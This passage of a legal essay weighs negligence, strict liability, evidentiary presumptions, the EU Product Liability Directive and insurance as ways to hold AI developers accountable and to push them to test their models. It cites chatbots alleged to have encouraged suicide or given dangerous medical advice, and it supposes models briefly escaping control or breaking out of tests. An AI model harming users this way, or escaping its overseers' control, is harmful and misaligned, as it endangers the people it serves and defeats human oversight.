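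He also finds gaps in products liability. It applies only when a firm sells or distributes a product, so it would miss harm from a model that a developer uses only internally or that a thief copies from the developer's servers. It would also miss harm caused by a human reviewer overlooking an obvious warning, because the model's design isn't at fault. Negligence covers all of these cases.

An injured person can usually sue for both defective design and negligence, but the two claims are not entirely separate. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find that the company had designed it negligently. A jury that finds no defect in a chatbot's design may therefore also reject a claim that the company tested it inadequately.

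### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that he didn't need to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

This is the origin of *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that helped the Toyota plaintiffs. American courts traditionally applied it only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the harm. Under the current Restatement, the test is instead whether accidents of that type ordinarily result from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. If so, the jury may infer that the defendant was negligent, but it doesn't have to.

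Ramakrishnan proposes a version of this rule for AI, which he calls the behavioural malfunction doctrine. Under it, if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, or agreed with a psychotic man that his mother was plotting to kill him, the family could show the jury the conversation and would need no further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

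Much depends on what counts as a malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers several definitions. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. This would not help a customer injured because a shop assistant mistakenly recommended mixing bleach and descaler, since the mistake is neither. Another definition covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. The customer could easily show this, because people expect a shop not to recommend a mixture that gives off poison gas. A third covers behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions.

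Part of his case for the doctrine is that independent expert witnesses are hard to find. Many former employees of the large laboratories probably still own shares in them, and other experts need the laboratories' permission to study their models. A family that can't find an expert may accept a poor settlement or never sue.

A firm that tested well could still win under this doctrine by using its test plans and results to persuade the jury that it had been careful. But it could no longer end the case early by pointing out that the plaintiff had no evidence of carelessness. Under the stronger version, it would also lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. A large developer can afford a trial, but a smaller firm that tested carefully might pay to settle a claim it would have won.

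Whether this is fair depends on how often a malfunction means that the firm was careless. Ramakrishnan reasons that a developer whose model behaves terribly either missed a serious risk it should have found, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This argument is persuasive if the fault is common, but less so for a model with 100 million conversations a day, because even very good testing leaves some rare faults.

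Suppose that careful developers' models give a terrible answer once in 10 million conversations, careless developers' models once in a million, and all the models are used equally often. If half of the developers are careless, their models give ten of every eleven terrible answers, and a jury that infers carelessness from such an answer will usually be right. If only one developer in 20 is careless, its model gives ten terrible answers for every 19 from the careful developers' models, and the jury's inference would be right only about a third of the time.

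A court could reduce this problem by letting the retailer show how rare the fault was. An expert might replay the customer's conversation 1,000 times on the same version of the chatbot. If the bleach answer came up 300 times, the retailer could hardly explain why its testing had missed the fault. If it came up once, and similar questions never produced it, the answer by itself would be weak evidence that the retailer had been careless.

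Another objection is that the doctrine might leave the public less well informed. When plaintiffs have to prove carelessness, they uncover facts about how companies behave, and the publicity can deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make injured people bear the burden of providing a public benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because juries award more against a company that behaved badly. The suits against OpenAI support him on this point, since many of the families have made detailed allegations about how the company rushed its tests.

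### Whether the missing test would have helped

An injured person must also show that the missing test would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil thinks this will be difficult because nobody can trace how the model arrived at its answer.

The retailer's staff spent an afternoon asking the chatbot about delivery times and refunds. Suppose a careful shop would have spent $2,000 to ask it 400 questions about hazardous products. The customer must show that those questions would have produced a dangerous answer, that the retailer would have acted on the finding, and that its fix would have prevented the answer the customer received.

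The model's opacity is less of an obstacle here than Weil suggests. An expert can run an omitted test on a stored copy of a chatbot, whereas nobody can go back and give a patient the right treatment. The expert could ask many thousands of questions to find how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers, then calculate the chance that 400 questions would have caught at least one. If the true rate is 1 in 400 and the questions are independent, that chance is 1 − (399/400)⁴⁰⁰, or 63%. The last column of this table assumes a 90% chance that the retailer would have acted and a 90% chance that its remedy would have worked.

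| Dangerous answers | Chance that 400 questions find one | Chance that testing would have spared the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 in 400 | 63% | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 27% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10% | 8% |

The customer therefore wins if the rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 400, where the chance that the test would have prevented the injury is just over half, and loses if it is 1 in 1,000, where the chance is 27%. Yet the retailer was clearly careless even at 1 in 1,000. With the earlier figures of 1,000 such questions a year and one $2 million injury for every 50 dangerous answers, the expected harm at that rate is $40,000 a year. A 27% chance of preventing it is worth almost $11,000, more than five times the cost of the test. The retailer could skip the test every year and never have to pay anyone. Weil's objection has force here, although the difficulty is statistical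 and a perfect view of the model's internals would not remove it.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of good claims. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, nobody can know whether the injured person would have read the warning, so many courts presume that the person would have heeded it (the heeding presumption). A court could similarly presume that a retailer that found the bleach answer would have blocked it, since the retailer would look foolish arguing the opposite. That presumption raises the customer's chance from 51% to 63% at a rate of 1 in 400, but only to 33% at 1 in 1,000, because it doesn't make the test any better at finding the fault.

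*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) goes further. Doctors at a naval hospital in Connecticut prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocrine, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The government admitted that the prescription was negligent, but it was hard to prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had made her ill. Judge Guido Calabresi upheld the award to her estate. He reasoned that an overdose is careless because it makes harmful side effects more likely, and that when such a side effect follows, a court may conclude that the overdose caused it. The careless party must then produce evidence that it did not.

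On this reasoning, omitting the product questions was careless because it made dangerous advice more likely to reach customers. One customer did receive such advice, so a jury could find that the omission caused the injury, even at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Of 100 customers injured in this way, about 73 would have been hurt even if the retailer had run the test. Zuchowicz's estate had a stronger case because it also had experts who blamed the drug. Under the ordinary rule, none of the 100 customers would receive anything, which is uncomfortable because the retailer was careless towards all of them. A court could instead award each customer 27% of the loss, so that the retailer's total payments matched the harm it caused. Some states already do something similar for patients whose doctors carelessly reduced their chance of recovery, though they seldom extend the idea beyond medicine.

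A California precedent, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), may suit omitted tests better. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so, and nobody saw what happened. The state's highest court required the motel to prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A firm that skips a test likewise leaves the injured person without the evidence the test would have produced. The comparison is weaker if the firm kept a copy of the model for an expert to examine, and stronger if it deleted the old version.

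Judges also tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is obvious. Ramakrishnan points out that a jury usually gives one verdict on the whole claim, without separate findings on breach and causation. An email in which a manager refused to pay for the product questions would therefore help the customer on both issues.

Omitted tests should be easiest to assess when the injury follows from a single piece of bad advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. An expert could put the same requests to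 the same model and count the dangerous answers. The Raines' case is much harder to reconstruct because their son's conversations went on for months and each reply depended on earlier ones.

### Blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt*.

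Under the law, an injured person must still prove breach and causation, and the defendant can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The retailer could not tell a California jury that the chatbot acted on its own when it recommended bleach, but it could say that it had asked the chatbot 400 sensible questions and that the fault was too rare to show up in the answers.

Some arguments will be harder to classify, such as a developer's claim that its agent's behaviour emerged in training and that nobody could have predicted it. The law lets a developer argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable but not that the agent acted by itself, and this claim combines the two arguments. A court could reasonably let the developer describe what it tested and knew, but stop it from suggesting that the agent is to blame.

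### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make some of these problems of proof much easier for injured people. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

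The Directive first helps people obtain evidence. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and the court can require that evidence to be in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to see a company's documents, so this will matter most in European countries where claimants have had few such rights.

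The Directive also tells courts when to presume the facts that an injured person would otherwise have to prove.

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect |
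| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The one about obvious malfunctions resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that the court presumes a defect instead of carelessness. The last row is meant for cases where a claimant would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

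Weil's problem largely disappears under these rules. The customer has to connect the injury to the chatbot's defect, but doesn't have to show that a test would have found it. For the same reason, a company gains less from having tested well. Its test results may help to show that the product was safe enough. It can also use a version of the "state of the art" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, although some countries may exclude it. But a developer that tested carefully is still liable if it missed a defect that someone could have found.

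The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims that would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so national rules still determine whether a European court would relax the requirement to prove causation in a negligence case.

The customer who breathed chlorine gas might need those national rules, because the Directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous version of the law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly advised leaving it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper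 a defective product.

A retailer could argue that its chatbot worked properly as software and only gave out wrong information. The customer would reply that a newspaper only carries advice that someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot exists to produce answers, and this chatbot's answer was dangerous. The customer seems to have the better argument, but no court has settled the point. If the retailer's argument succeeded, the customer would have to sue in negligence and prove that the retailer should have tested the chatbot with questions about bleach.

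## Whether liability for negligence discourages testing

Premise 5 is that a standard of care based on testing encourages firms to test. The objection is that a firm may be safer in court if it doesn't test, because much of the evidence in these lawsuits comes from the companies' own files. A failed evaluation or an email from a worried engineer can help an injured person win, and a firm that doesn't test creates fewer such records.

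Suppose the retailer's manager is deciding whether to put the 400 product questions to the chatbot. If every answer is safe, the results are evidence of care. If the bleach answer turns up and the retailer blocks it, the results are better evidence, because the test led to a safeguard. But if the retailer launches without blocking it, the results prove that the retailer knew of the danger. The customer's lawyer then no longer needs to rely on constructive knowledge, and can ask for punitive damages because the retailer consciously ignored a serious risk. The results also help the lawyer prove causation, since they show that a test could find the fault.

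A manager who deploys a model without asking it test questions may be careless, but has no test results that a customer could use as evidence. The customer must then prove what the questions would have revealed.

### Immunity for ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts had given chemical companies an incentive not to test their products. People who blame a product for their cancer must produce research showing that it can cause cancer, and usually only the manufacturer can do that research. If the manufacturer does none, most victims have no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If its research finds a risk, the company has produced evidence against itself. Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

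The "state of the art" defence may not protect even a manufacturer that tests thoroughly. Wagner points out that some states reject the defence and that the injured person usually chooses where to sue. A jury may also decide that the testing fell slightly short, in which case the manufacturer loses the defence and its own unfavourable test results can be used against it.

One of Wagner's examples is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that the drug company A.H. Robins began selling in 1971. Its tail string consisted of many fine filaments inside a sheath, and bacteria could travel up it into the womb. That year Wayne Crowder, a quality control supervisor at a Robins subsidiary, put some of the string in water and found that the water climbed inside it. His manager told him the string was not his responsibility. Robins went on selling the device without finding out whether the string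 carried bacteria. Thousands of women suffered infections, miscarriages or infertility, and some died. Robins went bankrupt in 1985 and had to fund a trust of more than $2 billion for the victims.

Ignorance eventually ruined Robins, partly because doctors could connect a pelvic infection with a device inside the patient. Wagner accepts that the incentive to stay ignorant may not exist when harm appears immediately or is easy to trace to one product. That exception covers the bleach answer, because the customer can use the conversation log to trace it to the chatbot.

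Other harms from AI are much harder to trace. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved in the attack (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). In that case, a developer that has never tested its model for this ability has little reason to fear a lawsuit from the victim.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to test may be stronger for AI developers than for most manufacturers. Regulators can press car and chemical makers to test their products and disclose the risks, but AI developers face much less of this pressure. The new state laws add some, but let developers choose their own tests. The consequences of ignorance are also worse, because society relies so heavily on these companies to find the risks, and nobody yet understands some of the gravest ones well.

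Developers nevertheless run many tests and publish some unflattering results, so fear of lawsuits is not their only consideration. Ramakrishnan agrees that treating them as wholly self-interested would be a mistake, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### A test that costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the fault, and a $10 million remedy would then cut the harm to $20 million. On average the test and remedy cost $2 million and prevent $8 million of harm, so the Hand formula requires the test.

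The developer's own costs may favor skipping the test, because injured people will then have trouble proving their claims. Suppose they recover only 15% of their losses, so that the developer's expected bill is 10% × 15% × $100 million, or $1.5 million. If it tests, it spends the $2 million. Suppose also that people the remedy fails to protect use the test records to recover their full losses, which adds $2 million on average. Testing then costs the developer $4 million, which is $2.5 million more than not testing.

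Changing the legal rule changes the comparison:

| Legal rule | Cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as above | $1.5 million | $4 million | Skip |
| Negligence, with full protection for a firm that tests and applies the remedy | $1.5 million | $2 million | Skip |
| Negligence, with causation presumed against a firm that skipped the test, so that victims recover 50% | $5 million | $4 million | Test |
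| Negligence, with triple damages for failing to investigate | $4.5 million | $4 million | Test |
| Strict liability, where victims can easily trace the harm to the model | $10 million | $4 million | Test |
| Strict liability, where only 30% of losses can be traced without the developer's records | $3 million | $4 million | Skip |

Rewarding the careful firm with this protection does not change its choice here, because not testing is still cheaper. But the protection does reduce how much victims of an untested model would have to recover before testing paid for itself, from more than 40% of their losses to 20%.

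Once the developer has found the fault, it will pay at most $30 million in total if it applies the remedy, but could pay the full $100 million plus punitive damages if it ignores the fault. Negligence law therefore gives firms a strong reason to act on a bad result but can give them only a weak reason to look for one. Premise 5 is most convincing for dangers that are easy to trace and for tests that competitors already run, because a jury can easily see what was missing.

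### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, nobody would have to decide whether the developer had tested enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power. It is harder to show that a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care, and for this his July 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, relies on model behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent. On this view, a developer could do every test that a court would demand and still release a very dangerous model. Having to pay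 for any remaining harm would give the developer a reason to invent better tests or delay the release.

The limits of testing therefore support Weil's case. If 300 million clean runs are not enough to justify releasing a model that might cause a $200 billion disaster, a developer that has completed them has not removed the danger. But a risk that nobody can rule out is not necessarily highly significant, and a court would need some positive evidence of its size.

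The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes that legislatures impose strict liability for the worst cases, while the institute's other model bill would have courts weigh the quality of a developer's testing. The two main reasons it gives for strict liability are that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the companies hold the evidence about training and safety decisions.

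The bill would apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or at least $1 billion of property destruction. The harm could come from one event or build up over twelve months, so separate deaths connected with a popular chatbot might together qualify.

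Deployers such as the retailer would be exempt, and a developer could not use its contracts to make them pay. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Existing negligence claims would remain available, including to the customer who breathed chlorine gas.

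### Lost benefits, insolvency and missing evidence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model does, while other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds security flaws would save the public $100 million, earn its developer $10 million and, even with every sensible safeguard, help criminals do $20 million of damage. Releasing it would clearly benefit society on balance, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million by doing so and would therefore withhold it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing for the damage and could release the model.

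Weil's answer to complaints about cost is that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford to insure its practices, the system is steering it away from activities that do more harm than good. That is right when the company captures most of the benefit of its model, but it is a poor answer in the security example, where the company would hold back a model that does far more good than harm.

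Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and a more profitable way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. A developer worth less than $1 trillion loses everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. It has some reason to do so under a negligence rule, because a jury might not hold it liable if it had taken more care.

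How much this helps depends on where courts set the standard. Ramakrishnan's earlier example involves a $200 billion catastrophe and a developer worth $5 billion. A $10 million safety regime leaves a 1% risk of the catastrophe, a $50 million regime leaves 0.5%, and a $200 million regime leaves 0.1%. The developer can never lose more than its $5 billion, so its total expected costs are as follows:

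| Safety regime | Under strict liability | If reasonable care means the $50 million regime | If reasonable care means the $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest testing regime, which costs $10 million. A negligence standard that requires the $50 million regime gets the developer to spend more, because meeting the standard saves it money. But the Hand formula requires the $200 million regime, and if courts insist on that, the developer goes back to spending $10 million. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is therefore only partly correct, because neither rule can make a self-interested firm spend $200 million to avoid a small chance of losing $5 billion.

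Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller disasters, to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have money. If one in every 500 incidents in which a model briefly escapes control would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer would owe about $2 billion for each incident. But a court would have almost no evidence for estimating that ratio, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the incident did $10 million of actual damage, a $2 billion award would be 200 times as large. Such awards would also give developers a strong reason not to record their near misses.

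Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would make the problem of missing evidence worse. A developer that publishes its model's weights makes misuse more likely, but keeps no logs that could help the victims of a cyberattack prove that the model was involved. Under negligence, the developer has to consider that a jury may call the release careless. Strict liability removes that consideration, because liability no longer depends on the developer's care. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule makes publishing weights less attractive, but victims would still have to identify the model.

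### Whether insurers can do the checking

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes another answer to insolvency, which is to require developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike an auditor hired by the developer, an insurer that misjudges a model pays for the mistake. Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. An AI insurer could likewise charge more for a model that is hard to evaluate, which would give its developer a reason to test.

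This would directly weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because the developer would pay for ignorance every year, not only after losing a lawsuit. But Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this, because insurers have already failed at something similar with cyberattacks. Companies seldom had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers had little information about how often attacks happened or what they cost. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

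Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were careful. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because customers disliked anything more intrusive. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Their own claims files did not always show which safeguards had been in place, sometimes because lawyers supplied by the insurers kept that information out of the record in case it helped someone sue.

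Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, except where accidents are frequent and visible, as with self-driving cars. Insurers might reduce their customers' liability without making anyone safer. The retailer's insurer could ask whether the retailer had "tested the chatbot" and accept a ticked box, even though staff had only asked the chatbot about delivery times.

Weil accepts that the most extreme risks are uninsurable. He puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could cover. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, much as American nuclear operators do. He also argues that precautions such as secure test environments, taken against smaller losses, help to prevent the largest. That seems plausible for models that break out of tests, but less so for models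 that help with biological weapons, where there may be few small accidents to insure.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection to broad strict liability. An injured customer's health insurance may already cover two weeks in hospital. If the developer also has to insure against that bill, people pay for the cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of AI products. They could be worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer, because the extra insurance could cost more than the added safety was worth. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but it has less force against the Future of Life Institute's bill, which is limited to catastrophes.

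It is also unclear how much insurance will be available. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They point out that many existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance started similarly small and grew into a $16.6 billion American business. But that growth does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism that cyber insurance did little to improve security.

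### Different rules for different uses

The law could apply negligence to some AI and strict liability to other AI. Abraham and Sharkey would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and a special statute according to how people use the AI and what kind of harm it does. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat it all as a service governed by negligence, or to give it all the kind of immunity that websites have for their users' posts.

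Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* gives a more detailed version of this approach. Where certain conditions hold, a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay injured people fixed benefits without proof of fault, and they would give up their right to sue under state law. For financial and legal advice, Logue would keep the existing duties of care and loyalty and add strict liability when an AI system carries out an instruction wrongly.

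Mixed liability rules suit AI built for one purpose. A carmaker knows how its driving software will be used, so it can find out which rule applies before testing it. A developer of a general-purpose model may face several rules at once, because one customer uses the model to sell cleaning products and another uses it to rank surgical patients. The developer would probably plan for the strictest rule that might apply, or leave more of the risk to its customers. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to sort cases by the size of the harm avoids this problem, but nobody knows how large the harm will be until it happens.

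### Making firms investigate

Legislatures and courts could also keep negligence but make defendants that don't test more likely to be held liable. In 1997 Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had not done basic safety testing. Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. For example, proving that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals and three million others for comparison. A manufacturer should not lose a case for failing to do that, but it could reasonably lose for doing no tests at all. Similarly, a court could presume causation against a retailer that never asked about bleach, but not against a developer that failed to run 300 million conversations.

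Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, goes further and proposes that liability rules require companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. This builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can order a defendant to fund the missing research. For a chatbot, this might mean paying an independent laboratory to measure how often the model encourages suicide. Such an order would help later victims even if the first family to sue could not prove its case.

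Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making developers pay extra damages if they lose a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. This penalty is weakest for the harms that are hardest to trace, because it applies only when the developer loses in court. In the example above, triple damages are just enough to make testing cheaper than not testing. If victims of an untested model recovered only 5% of their losses instead of 15%, the multiple would have to be more than eight.

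He also suggests extra damages for developers that did not employ credible outside evaluators. After a catastrophe, their directors and senior managers could be personally liable. This would partly overcome the problem of insolvency, because executives who expect the company to go bankrupt would still fear losing their own savings. Another proposal would penalise a developer if its failure to use a comparable rival's precaution plausibly led to a catastrophe. Birch would then have good reason to copy Alder's replay of old conversations before it became customary, although firms might also copy expensive precautions of little value.

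Lawmakers could instead reduce the legal risk to a firm of knowing about a problem. American courts already refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that firms are not afraid to make repairs, but they generally admit the tests that showed a repair was necessary. Some states have allowed companies to keep their internal environmental audits out of court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency preferred to reduce penalties for companies that found their own violations, reported them promptly and corrected them.

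The federal approach is a better model for AI. If a developer could keep its evaluations secret, an injured person would lose the evidence to show that the testing was inadequate, and a jury could not judge the developer's care by its testing. A law could instead bar punitive damages when a developer promptly discloses a fault and takes reasonable steps to correct it, while keeping the evaluation records open to the court. The developer would still have to compensate people it carelessly injured, but it would have less reason to fear what a test might reveal.

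All these remedies depend on a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, which is one reason he now wants regulation before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI, but he now thinks highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

Schwarcz and Wolff support rules that require companies to report risks and incidents, partly because the reports would show which safeguards work. They think such reporting for cybersecurity could have begun twenty years earlier if governments had not left it to insurers. Regulators would face some of the same uncertainty as juries about which tests are good enough. But if a developer cannot lawfully release its model without testing for a danger, it can no longer save money by skipping the test, even if people harmed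 by the model could never have proved their case.
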